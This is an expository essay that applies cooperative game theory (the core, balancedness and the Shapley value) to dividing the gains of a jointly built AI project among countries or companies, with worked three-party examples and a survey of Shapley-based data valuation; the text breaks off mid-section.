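# Keeping Coalitions Inside a Jointly Controlled AI: The Core, the Shapley Value and Their Rivals

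## Modelling a shared AI project as a game between coalitions

In a shared AI project, several parties (countries, companies or peoples) build one AI together and have it act for all of them. One may bring data centres, another money and another engineers, and together they can train a better system than any of them could alone. But a group of partners that thinks it gets too little from the project can leave with its own machines and people and start a second one. The remaining partners then have a weaker AI and perhaps a rival.

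Problems of this kind belong to cooperative game theory. Game theory in general studies decisions whose results depend on what several players choose. Non-cooperative theory, its better-known half, models individual players, and an agreement counts only if each player would keep it out of self-interest. Cooperative theory, as Serrano (2007) describes it in *Cooperative Games*, models groups of players. It takes as given that a group has formed and what the group can achieve, then works out how much each player ends up with. It leaves out details such as how a group would organise its exit, who would make the first offer and who would know about it. According to Serrano, its conclusions therefore do not depend on such details, while non-cooperative predictions can be very sensitive to them. That seems a reasonable trade for a project whose partners have not yet written their contract.

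### Principals, coalitions and standalone value

A principal is a party on whose behalf the shared AI acts, and N is the set of all principals. A coalition S is any group of one or more principals, and the grand coalition is N itself. Three principals A, B and C can form seven coalitions: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. With n principals there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, so ten principals can form 1,023, which is more than any negotiator will examine one by one.

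The standalone value of a coalition, v(S), is what S could secure for itself if it left and acted alone. For the grand coalition N, which includes every player, v(N) is the yield of the joint project. The characteristic function v assigns a value to every coalition, with v = 0 for the empty one. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) defines a game by only the set of players and this function, so the values have to reflect everything an analyst knows about chips, staff, law and politics. Serrano points out that they also assume outsiders cannot stop S from getting v(S). This assumption is doubtful if the outsiders still own the stronger AI.

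The value v(S) is easiest to read as revenue, meaning the money that coalition S could earn from an AI of its own, less the cost of building it. It could also be access, measured in hours of use or priority in the queue when the machines are busy. Safety can enter as well, most simply as a cost to subtract. In the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, Bullard (2025), a research scientist at DeepMind, suggests something similar for teams of AI agents, with a trade-off between the tasks a team can do and a safety cost. Value could also be a say over the AI's objective, meaning how much each principal's aims count when the aims conflict.

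These goods cannot all be divided in the same way. One partner can give up revenue to another, but an AI that is safe is largely safe for all the partners, so there is little to divide. To add revenue, access, safety and influence into one figure, an analyst has to choose exchange rates between them, which the principals may not accept.

### Transferable utility

Using a single number, v(S), for each coalition S also assumes that its members can split that number in any way they like, one for one, as they could split a sum of money. This assumption, called transferable utility, is a special case of Serrano's general formulation, in which a coalition has a set of attainable outcomes, each listing what every member gets. Under transferable utility, that set contains every list whose entries add up to v(S) or less.

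Shapley and Shubik state that, in a market, this assumption requires an "ideal money", free from income effects or transfer costs. No money is lost when it changes hands, and a partner's valuation of everything else does not change as it grows richer or poorer. Each principal must have some scale on which a payment takes from the payer exactly what it adds to the recipient. This does not imply that a unit of money benefits a rich country and a poor one equally in some deeper sense. Revenue from an AI comes fairly close to meeting the requirement, but a say over the AI's objective may not.

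### Divisions, mergers and complaints

A division is a list x of payments, one for each principal, and x(S) is the total that the members of S receive. The division is feasible if x(N) ≤ v(N), meaning that the partners hand out no more than the project yields. If they waste nothing, x(N) = v(N). Game theorists call a division an "imputation" if it hands out exactly v(N) and gives each principal at least what it could get alone. An imputation may still give a pair or larger group less than its members could get by acting together.

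To see whether a group has a grievance, compare what it could get with what it is getting. The excess of S under the division x is

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

If the excess is positive, S could leave and give each of its members more than the division does, so S blocks the division. If the excess is negative, S as a whole would lose that amount by leaving.

One more property concerns mergers. A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose value by joining. In symbols, for any S and T with no member in common,

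v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The reason to expect superadditivity is that a merged group could always keep running its two old projects side by side and be no worse off. This argument fails when merging itself makes the partners less effective, for instance if one partner's security rules slow down the other's staff. In an example from Bullard, several smaller teams of AI agents make better use of the agents' skills than one team containing all of them. Whether superadditivity holds for a shared AI depends on the technology and the partners, so it needs to be checked.

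If superadditivity holds, the partners cannot get a larger total by splitting into separate projects than by staying together. But it may still be that no way of dividing that total gives every group a reason to stay.

### Two value tables

Three invented principals are enough to show the structure.

The partners in Example 1 are unequal. Suppose A is a large country with laboratories and data centres, B is a company with a small research team, and C is a country with cheap electricity and useful data but nobody who can build a model.

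| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v | 40 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

The unit could be billions of euros over the life of the system. The choice of unit doesn't affect the bargaining, because multiplying every entry by the same positive number wouldn't change any group's reasons to stay or leave.

The value a partner adds depends on who has already joined. C is worth nothing alone and adds nothing to B, which is worth 10 with or without C. But C raises the value of A from 40 to 50, and the value of A and B together from 60 to 100.

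A "coalitional skill game", the kind of model Bullard describes, can produce these numbers. Each player has some skills, each task requires certain skills, and a coalition collects the rewards of all the tasks its members can perform. Bullard's players are AI agents, but principals with compute, talent and data can take their place. Suppose A alone can do tasks worth 40, and B alone can do tasks worth 10. Tasks worth another 10 need both A and B, tasks worth another 10 need A and C, and tasks worth 30 need all three. Adding up the rewards each coalition can collect reproduces the table, with the grand coalition collecting 40 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 30 = 100.

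There are six ways of merging two separate coalitions here:

| Merger | Separate total | Merged value |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 50 | 60 |
| A with C | 40 | 50 |
| B with C | 10 | 10 |
| A with BC | 50 | 100 |
| B with AC | 60 | 100 |
| C with AB | 60 | 100 |

No merger loses value, so the game is superadditive.

Suppose the partners settle on 40 for A, 55 for B and 5 for C. The payments add up to 100, and no partner gets less than it could get alone. But A and C together receive only 45, while v(AC) is 50, so their excess is 5. They could leave and pay A 43 and C 7, which would make both better off. The pair AB has an excess of 60 − 95 = −35 under the same division, so A and B would lose by leaving together.

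Example 2 has three equal partners.

| Coalition | Any one alone | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value v | 20 | 80 | 100 |

These values could arise if each partner can do separate work worth 20, and any two partners can together carry out a large project worth 40 that needs doing only once. Two partners then get 20 + 20 + 40 = 80, and three get 20 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 100.

This game is also superadditive, but only just. Two single partners raise their combined value from 40 to 80 by merging, but a pair and a single partner are worth 80 + 20 = 100 apart and exactly 100 together. The last partner to join therefore adds only the 20 it would have earned alone. In Example 1, by contrast, the last partner to join adds much more than its standalone value: 90 against 40 for A, 50 against 10 for B, and 40 against 0 for C. Although both projects yield 100, their partners are in very different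 bargaining positions.

### Standalone value is an estimate

The values in the tables are more certain than any a real negotiator would have. Nobody can observe v(AC) while the partners stay together, because it depends on an AI that A and C have not built. To estimate it, an analyst has to guess how many engineers would follow A and C, how long the new system would take to train and what the remaining partner would do in the meantime. A and C are best placed to make these guesses, but a high estimate helps them in negotiations.

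Fairly small errors in estimating a coalition's value can matter. In the division of 40, 55 and 5, A and C receive 45 between them, and their complaint depends on v(AC) being 50. If the true figure were 44, their excess would be −1 and leaving would be a mistake, but they might still leave if they believed the figure was 50. Predicting a break-up therefore depends on the potential leavers' own estimate. An arbitrator judging whether their complaint is justified needs the true figure, or the best available estimate of it.

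### Where the model came from

The idea of a bargain that no group can upset is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) described people who can "recontract", or drop one bargain for another without the consent of everyone in the first. He called a contract a final settlement if no recontracting within the field of competition could change it. In one of his illustrations, which resembles a joint AI project, labourers, capitalists and a manager agree how much each will sacrifice and by what principle they will distribute the joint product. He noted that some of his reasoning applied to the political struggle for power as well as the commercial struggle for wealth. He also saw that there may be an indefinite number of final settlements, so requiring stability need not narrow the choice to one division.

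*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, set out the mathematical form in 1944 and made the characteristic function the basis of its theory of coalitions. One division dominates another if some coalition prefers it and has the power to bring it about. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined a solution as a set of divisions in which none dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it. This definition proved awkward to use. By 1968 Shapley and Shubik, building on a game found by Lucas, had described a market with ten traders that has no such solution.

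The core is a simpler idea: the set of divisions that no coalition can block. It took shape among graduate students at Princeton in the early 1950s. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, reports that Lloyd Shapley, Martin Shubik and Donald Gillies discussed it there, and that Shubik, who was expected to know some economics, pointed out that Edgeworth already had the idea.

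Historians and theorists disagree about who defined the core first. Serrano credits a 1959 paper by Gillies. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds it both in a 1952 note by Shapley and in Gillies's thesis, which Gordon dates to 1953. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues for a 1955 text by Shapley and against Gillies. They may disagree partly about what counts as defining it. According to Gordon, Gillies's thesis discussed the core while examining von Neumann and Morgenstern's solutions and what they have in common, whereas Shapley developed it as a solution in its own right while lecturing at Princeton in autumn 1953. Shapley also proposed the division rule now called the Shapley value in 1953.

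### Five views on the division

A table of standalone values does not determine who should get what. Serrano distinguishes between using a division rule to predict where free bargaining will end and using it to recommend a division that follows from principles one accepts. He treats the core mainly as a prediction and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation, but adds that authors do not always agree on this classification. So the five views conflict partly because they are answers to different questions.

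The first view gives every group at least what it could get alone, and the core is the set of divisions that do this. Supporters of the Shapley value would give each principal the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the principals could have joined. When every division leaves some group with less than it could get alone, the least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, and the nucleolus then does the same for the next largest, and so on. Egalitarians set bargaining strength aside and ask for equal shares, or for shares according to need. On the fifth view, the principals agree on a weight for each one's aims, make the weighted sum the AI's objective and accept whatever division results.

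## The case for giving every group what it could get alone

A division x is in the core if it hands out everything the project yields and leaves no coalition with less than its standalone value. In symbols, the core of the game v is the set of all x for which

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

In terms of complaints, no coalition has a positive excess. The condition applies to single principals, pairs and every larger group, so with ten principals a division must distribute the whole total and pass 1,022 tests.

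Defenders of the core start from the fact that partners in a shared AI project can usually walk out. In what Serrano calls "unfettered coalitional interaction", any group can get together and act on a better plan. If a project pays A and C less than they could earn together, it lasts only as long as they don't notice, don't organise or feel loyal. A core division removes the motive for leaving, so it doesn't depend on any of these.

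A core division also survives partial renegotiation. Serrano describes several attempts to derive the core from axioms, and this property, called consistency, is the key axiom in all of them. Suppose three partners with the values of Example 1 agree on 55 for A, 30 for B and 15 for C. C signs, and A and B then reopen their own shares, each free to hire C at the agreed 15. They have 85 to divide. A could get 40 alone, or 50 − 15 = 35 by working with C. B could get 10 alone and would lose money by hiring C. Since 55 and 30 exceed these alternatives, neither can force a change. The same holds for any core division and any group of partners who reopen it.

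### No group subsidises the rest

Economists who study public utilities arrived at the same condition from a different question. A post office provides letter, parcel and other services over one network, and its regulator wants to know whether the customers of one service are paying for another. Gerald Faulhaber answered this question in 1975 by treating each service as a player in a cooperative game. *Approaches To Public Utility Pricing*, a chapter on postal pricing from India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, quotes his definition, under which prices are subsidy-free if supplying one service leaves the customers of the others paying "no higher than they would pay by themselves".

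Write r(S) for the revenue from a group of services S and C(S) for the cost of supplying that group alone. The enterprise breaks even, so r(N) = C(N). Under Faulhaber's stand-alone test, r(S) ≤ C(S) for every group. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a condition on all the other services:

r(N∖S) ≥ C(N) − C(S).

The others must bring in at least the cost they add, which regulators call the incremental cost test. According to *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, guidance from Australia's competition regulator (the ACCC), the stand-alone test shows whether a service is the source of a subsidy and the incremental test shows whether it is the recipient. In an enterprise that exactly breaks even, the two tests are equivalent, because if one group overpays, the others must underpay.

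For a project that divides a gain, the inequalities turn round. If x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S), then

x(N∖S) ≤ v(N) − v(S),

so no group takes out more than it adds to the rest. The division of 40, 55 and 5 in Example 1 fails this test. B adds 50 to what A and C could do without it and receives 55. The extra 5 is exactly what A and C are missing.

The core has some moral appeal as well as practical appeal, because a group that receives less than it could earn alone is subsidizing its partners, perhaps without having agreed to. Members can still choose to make such a gift, but comparing each group's share with what it could earn alone shows them who is giving it and how large it is.

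### The core of Example 1

Each principal needs at least its standalone value, and can receive at most what it adds to the other two.

| Principal | Least it can receive | Most it can receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| B | 10 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 − 60 = 40 |

Any three payments within these limits that sum to 100 are in the core, because with three principals the floor for each pair is the same condition as the ceiling for the principal left out. So the core contains 55, 30 and 15, but also 90, 10 and 0, which gives almost everything to A.

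An equal split is not in the core. Each principal would get 33⅓, but A could get 40 alone. B and C would together receive 66⅔ while adding only 60 to what A can do alone, so A would be subsidizing them by 6⅔. A split of 40 for A and 30 each for B and C is in the core, so partners who care about equality can get fairly close to an equal split here without giving A a reason to leave.

### When no division passes the test

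In Example 2, any two partners can get 80 on their own, so a stable division of the project's 100 can give the third at most 20. The same limit applies to each partner, so a stable division could pay out at most 60 in total. However the partners divide the full 100, at least one of them gets more than 20 and is subsidized by the other two, so the core is empty.

If A, B and C start with equal shares of 33⅓, A and B can leave together and take 40 each, which leaves C with 20. C then offers A 45 to desert B and keeps 35. B now has 20, so B offers C an even split of 80, which leaves A out. Each move makes both movers better off, and another such move is always available.

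Olga Bondareva, in 1962 and 1963, and Lloyd Shapley, in 1967, found the general condition that separates Example 1 from Example 2. It uses balancing weights. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, such that for every principal the weights of all the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. Manea (2017), in the MIT lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, explains the weights as time. Every principal has one unit of time to spread over its coalitions, and a coalition that is active for a fraction λ(S) of the time, with all its members present, earns λ(S)v(S). The game is balanced if no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition:

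Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for every set of balancing weights.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game with transferable utility has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced.

In Example 2, suppose each of the three pairs has a weight of one half. Each partner belongs to two pairs, so spending half its time in each uses all of its time. The timetable earns ½ × 80 + ½ × 80 + ½ × 80 = 120, which is more than 100, so the core is empty. The same weights in Example 1 give ½ × (60 + 50 + 10) = 60, which is below 100.

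The partners in Example 2 cannot settle even though merging never destroys value. Superadditivity compares the grand coalition only with ways of splitting the partners into separate groups, where everyone works full time in one group. Whether they can settle also depends on balanced sets, which Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, calls "generalized partitions". In his example with four players, player 1 forms a pair with each of the others for a third of the time, and players 2, 3 and 4 work as a trio for their remaining two thirds. For three principals in a superadditive game, the only additional timetable to check is the one in which each pair works together half the time. The timetable is a way of adding up overlapping groups' claims on the same money, so it doesn't have to be a practical way to run an AI laboratory.

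The proof turns the search for a core division into a problem in linear programming, the branch of mathematics that finds the best value of a sum under linear constraints. Look for the smallest total payment that would satisfy everybody:

minimise x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S.

The grand coalition is itself one of the coalitions, so the answer can't be below v(N). If the answer equals v(N), the project can afford to satisfy every group and the core has a member. If it is higher, no division works. Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual is

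maximise Σ λ(S)v(S), subject to λ(S) ≥ 0 and, for each principal, weights that sum to 1.

That is the search for the timetable that earns the most. By the duality theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value, so the smallest total payment that satisfies every group is no more than v(N) exactly when no timetable earns more than v(N). In Example 2 that value is 120. Paying each partner 40 would satisfy every pair, but the project is 20 short of that total.

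One direction needs no duality at all. If x is in the core, then for any balancing weights

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S)x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The first step holds because every coalition gets at least its standalone value, and the second holds because the weights on each principal's payment add up to 1.

*On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) notes that Bondareva worked from linear-programming duality while Shapley used convex cones. *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022) traces both proofs to the same theorem about separating sets with a hyperplane. The balance condition determines whether the core has any members but does not describe them. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) credits later work by Shapley and Shubik with the "right" use of duality for describing them. A simpler condition, convexity, is sufficient for the core to have members. Example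 1 meets this condition, but Example 2 does not.

### Too many answers, or none

The core often doesn't settle how to divide money. In Example 1 it allows A anything from 40 to 90, so partners who have agreed to stay in the core still have most of the division to argue about. In Example 2 the core contains no division at all, although the partners still have 100 to divide.

Defenders can accept both points, because they do not offer the core as a full theory of fairness. They offer it as a necessary test of whether a division will last, and partners can use contribution, need or any other standard to choose among the divisions that pass. Serrano likewise reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability. By checking for an empty core before signing, the partners in Example 2 would learn that no adjustment of shares will hold them together, and that they need a penalty for leaving, an outside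 subsidy or some other change to the game.

This defence is weaker when the core is empty. Every division then fails the test, so the test gives the partners no reason to think equal shares of 33⅓ are any safer than giving one of them the whole 100. They need a second principle to rank the divisions.

### The weight of outside options

Principals with good alternatives do well in the core, whatever the source of those alternatives. In the simplest case, which Manea gives, two players divide one dollar and could get p and q respectively on their own. The core gives the first player at least p and the second at least q. If p and q are both zero, every split is in the core, and if p + q is more than 1, no split is. Effort and need do not affect which splits are in the core, so in Example 1 it makes no difference whether A has data centres because it invested early or because it stopped the others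 from buying chips.

The results can be harsh. Suppose a project worth 100 needs one data centre and one team of engineers. There are two identical data centres, each with a different owner, but only one team. Either owner adds nothing once the other has joined, so the only division in the core gives the engineers 100 and the owners nothing. If one owner drops out, the other can receive anything from 0 to 100.

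A defender of the core would answer that we can use it to account for bargaining power without approving of that power, and that ignoring it can hurt the weak. If B and C insist on equal shares and A leaves, they have 10 between them, when a division in the core could have given them as much as 60.

NIPFP finds that when a utility must break even and also pursue equity, its best prices are generally not subsidy-free. The chapter then considers keeping prices subsidy-free and having the government help poorer customers through taxes and subsidies. This works for a post office because the government behind it can tax. An international AI project would usually have no one with that power, so partners who want to help a poor member may have to give it a larger share, up to the point where another group would rather leave.

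### Bargaining, commitment and knowledge

In 1994 Perry and Reny modeled the bargaining that the definition of the core leaves out. In their model, which Manea describes, anyone may speak at any time. A proposal names a coalition and a division of its value, and it becomes binding once every member of the coalition accepts. The members can then leave and collect their shares, but if one leaves, they all must. They can also wait for something better, and delay does not reduce anyone's payoff.

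Perry and Reny studied equilibria in which players respond only to who is still present and which proposals are open or binding. Every outcome of such an equilibrium is in the core. If one were not, some group would have a plan that all its members preferred. One member could propose it early, and each of the others in turn would do best to accept. Every core division can also result from this kind of bargaining, if each smaller set of players would also have a non-empty core on its own.

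So free bargaining can lead to the core, but the proof relies on binding agreements, known values and no loss from delay. Governments negotiate slowly, and two partners planning an exit may not trust each other, so a division outside the core could last for years. Defenders of the core can respond by lowering the standalone values to account for these obstacles. If organising an exit would reduce the joint standalone value of A and C by at least 5, the division of 40, 55 and 5 enters the core. Defenders can then still claim that a division must be in the core to last, but the claim depends on numbers that are even harder to estimate.

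Experience with regulation gives some reason to worry about those numbers. *Against the Stand-Alone-Cost Test in U.S. Freight Rail Regulation*, by an economist in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describes the test as expensive and time-consuming and finds only a tenuous link between its use and Faulhaber's theory. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) reported that people had often misunderstood and misapplied his tests.

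Telser (1994), in *The Usefulness of Core Theory in Economics*, nevertheless thought the theory's reputation for abstraction undeserved and recommended it for practical problems in industry. The Shapley value, one of the core's rivals, also depends on the value of every coalition, and Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, generalised it for joint projects with so many participants that finding all the values would be impractical. The core has a practical advantage here, because a single reliable estimate, for one group that is seriously thinking of leaving, can be enough to show that a division is outside the core, even though proving that a division is in the core can take the value of every coalition.

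## The case for shares by contribution

The core contains a wide range of divisions in Example 1 and none in Example 2. Partners who want a single division could pay each principal for what it adds to the project, but that amount depends on which others have already joined. In Example 1, paying each principal what the project would lose without it would take 90 + 50 + 40 = 180, and the project yields only 100. Paying each principal what it adds when it comes first, which is its standalone value, would take 40 + 10 + 0 = 50 and leave half the yield undivided.

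Shapley's solution was to take an average. Suppose the principals join one at a time, and each newcomer receives the amount by which it raises the group's value. In any single order, these payments add up to v(N), because the group's value starts at zero and ends at v(N). The Shapley value is each principal's average payment over all possible orders, of which Example 1 has six.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
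|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The division of 60, 25 and 15 is in the core. Each pair receives more than it could get by leaving: 85 rather than 60 for A and B, 75 rather than 50 for A and C, and 40 rather than 10 for B and C.

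With n principals, the share of principal i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange those who come earlier and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come later. For C, the formula gives ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 10 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅓ × 40 = 15.

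The players don't actually have to join in any of these orders. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the result an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects, and later theorists derived it from models of bargaining in which chance decides the order. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (2005) treats the result as an expected payment and measures its risk by the standard deviation of the player's marginal contribution. For C, this standard deviation is about 18, more than C's average contribution of 15. Because C would get nothing in half the orders, a fixed payment of 15 also provides a kind of insurance.

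### The axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value starts from four conditions on a division rule.

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two principals that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payment.
- Null player: a principal that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the partners play two games, v and w, the payments in the combined game v + w are the sums of the payments in each.

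According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley himself listed three conditions because his version of efficiency already covered null players. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* credits him with proving that exactly one rule meets these conditions on all superadditive games.

The tasks behind Example 1 show why there is only one. Treat each group of tasks as a separate game. A and B keep the 40 and the 10 that they can earn alone. In the game worth 30 that needs all three principals, they are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 10 each. In the game worth 10 that needs A and B, C is a null player and the other two get 5 each, and A and C split the game that needs the two of them in the same way. Additivity then puts the pieces together:

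A: 40 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 60
B: 10 + 5 + 10 = 25
C: 5 + 10 = 15

Every game can be split up this way, though some pieces may have negative rewards. In Example 2, each pair has a joint task worth 40, and a reward of −80 for all three together cancels the double counting.

Littlechild and Owen used the same shortcut in 1973 to set landing charges at airports. Larger aircraft need longer runways, so all aircraft share the cost of the first stretch, and only those that need an extension share the cost of it. Suppose a small aircraft needs a runway costing 30, a medium one needs 50 and a large one 90. If each lands once, all three split the first 30 equally, the medium and large aircraft split the next 20, and the large one pays the last 40. The charges are 10, 20 and 60. Partners who need computing clusters of different sizes could divide the cost of a shared one in the same way.

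Efficiency and symmetry are hard to object to. Additivity is less obvious, but it has a practical advantage. Partners with two unrelated projects get the same total whether they sign one contract or two, so nobody gains by bundling them. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, doubt that additivity matters when the players supply training data. Supporters of additivity in that setting treat each test question as a separate game and want the scores to add up. Yan and Procaccia reply that one can define a single game on the whole test set from the start.

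The case for the Shapley value doesn't depend on additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, a working paper that preceded his 1985 article, kept efficiency and symmetry and added one condition, strong monotonicity. This requires that a principal's payment not fall if a change in the game doesn't reduce its marginal contribution to any coalition. Young proved that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. For a shared AI project, strong monotonicity seems a better defence than additivity, because a partner deciding whether to build another data centre wants to know that contributing more won't reduce its share. Young also noted that the nucleolus fails even a weaker condition, that nobody should lose when only the total yield rises.

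*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the value of a game v even when applied only to v's own subgames and to sums and differences of them. This largely removes another possible complaint, that the axioms constrain what happens in games the partners will never play.

### One indispensable partner

The Shapley value and the core can give very different shares. Example 3 is the project from the previous section, which needs a team of engineers (A) and one of two identical data centres, one owned by B and the other by C.

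| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A comes first in two of the six orders and adds 100 in the other four, so its Shapley value is 66⅔. B adds 100 only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each receives 16⅔. The only division in the core gives A 100 and B and C nothing.

A and B would block the Shapley division. They receive 83⅓ together but could have 100 without C, so their excess is 16⅔. A could offer B 20 and keep 80, which is better for both. C, left with nothing, would then offer its data centre for less than 20, and B and C could keep undercutting each other until A has nearly everything.

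There is still a practical argument for the Shapley division. If the owners are paid nothing, neither has a reason to maintain its data centre, and if one closes, the other becomes as indispensable as A. The project may therefore want to pay for a spare, but it can't rely on that payment to hold the partners together. It would also need an exit penalty, or some other loss from leaving, that totals at least 16⅔ for A and either owner if they leave together.

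The same caution applies in Example 2, where the Shapley value is, by symmetry, an equal division of 33⅓ each, and every pair gets 13⅓ less than it could get on its own. In any superadditive game, a single principal's Shapley value is at least its standalone value, because it adds at least that much to any group it joins. Pairs and larger groups have no such guarantee, except in special classes such as convex games, where the Shapley value always lies in the core.

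### Paying for data and models

The largest recent test of the Shapley value comes from machine learning. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) treated each source of training data as a player and the performance of a model trained on a set of sources as that set's value. In one experiment they valued patient records from 22 British health centres, used to predict cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that its records misled the model because age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but Nottingham's diagnosed patients were not significantly older than its healthy ones. If payments followed the values, the centre would owe money for sharing its records.

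They also stressed that a source has no universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other data. Even so, *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) described the method as increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in fields such as healthcare.

Unlike a sum of money, a shared AI can be copied for every partner. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, use this fact to reward each data owner with a model, giving a worse one to those who contributed less. The organiser makes a model worse by adding noise to the other owners' data before training. In their two-party example, the parties' own data are worth 7 and 5, and the combined data are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. If the first party gets the best model, worth 8, then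 rewards strictly proportional to the Shapley values give the second a model worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could have got by training alone.

Their remedy is to weaken the proportion. Party i receives a model worth

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v(N),

where φ* is the largest Shapley value and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1 rewards are proportional to contribution, and at ρ = 0 everyone gets the best model. In the example, any ρ up to about 0.92 gives the second party at least the 5 it could get alone, and ρ = 0.5 gives it about 6.2. The first party gets 8 in every case.

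So giving the second party a worse model saves nobody anything, at least directly. Its purpose is to reward contribution, and perhaps to persuade owners to bring good data. Competing companies may accept that, but partners in a public project could fairly ask why they should spend effort on making an AI worse, especially if that also makes it less safe.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the framework of Sim and colleagues but measures a participant's contribution by the proportion, rather than the absolute amount, by which they improve a coalition's model. Under this measure, raising a model's value from 10 to 20 earns more credit than raising it from 80 to 92. The variant satisfies the same fairness axioms as the original scheme, so those axioms don't determine which kind of contribution should count.

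Other researchers have moved from data to whole AI systems. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) treats AI agents with different skills as the players and subtracts each agent's computing cost from its credit. It builds on Shapley-Coop, a 2025 method for dividing rewards among self-interested agents after a task, but estimates Shapley values before the task to choose which agents to call. The evidence so far comes from a synthetic simulation. Eslami notes that the theorem placing the Shapley value in the core does not apply when extra agents bring diminishing returns, which is also the usual situation with data.

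Yan and Procaccia think data markets were wrong to choose the Shapley value. They argue that because suppliers can withhold their data, payments should be in the core, which the Shapley value doesn't ensure. They add that experiments on how people divide money in markets have supported the core more strongly than the Shapley value. When no core division exists, they use the least core.

Their own tests, however, mostly measured how much a model's accuracy changed when they removed the data that each method ranked highest or lowest. The least core did well. When Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the work, the least core was better at finding the most valuable data but otherwise performed about as well as the Shapley value or worse. Neither team observed suppliers deciding whether to leave, so the case for the core in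 data markets still rests mainly on the theory.

### Counting and measuring

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* that computing the Shapley value exactly often takes exponential time. Each added principal doubles the number of possible coalitions, and thirty principals can form more than a billion.

Researchers usually estimate the Shapley value by sampling. Ghorbani and Zou draw a random order, add the data sources one by one, record how much each improves the model, and average over many such orders. Within each order, they stop adding sources once the model performs almost as well as one trained on everything, and count the remaining contributions as zero. This can still take a lot of computation. In a test by Yan and Procaccia with only 200 data points, the method needed 2.17 million evaluations to converge. They also cite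 proofs that no efficient sampling method works well for every game. *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* proposes reducing the computation further by training a second model to predict the value of untested combinations.

The Shapley value is easy to calculate for a handful of countries, but the coalition values that go into it are still estimates. A data scientist can retrain a small model without one hospital's records, but nobody can do the equivalent for a national AI programme. Averaging slightly reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. If v(AC) in Example 1 were 44 instead of 50, the Shapley value would move only from 60, 25 and 15 to 59, 27 and 14, because each coalition's value is just one of several in the average.

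The partners also have to agree on what counts as a good model. Sim and colleagues describe two hospitals that pool data on diabetes, where one cares most about accuracy for women and the other for young patients. Any common test set favours one of them, and *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines how the structure of such a set distorts Shapley values. Sim and colleagues avoid needing a test set by measuring how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. But on two of their datasets, about 15% of the models that parties received as rewards scored higher on this measure than models trained on the party's own data, yet predicted worse.

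### Splitting, merging and copying

The formula takes the list of principals as given, and members can gain by changing it. In Example 3, suppose A registers its researchers and its engineers as two principals, both of them indispensable. B now adds 100 only when both parts of A come before it and C comes after, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. B's share falls from 16⅔ to 8⅓, as does C's, and A's two parts together get 83⅓ instead of 66⅔. If B and C instead merge into one principal, they become as indispensable as A, and their combined share rises from 33⅓ to 50.

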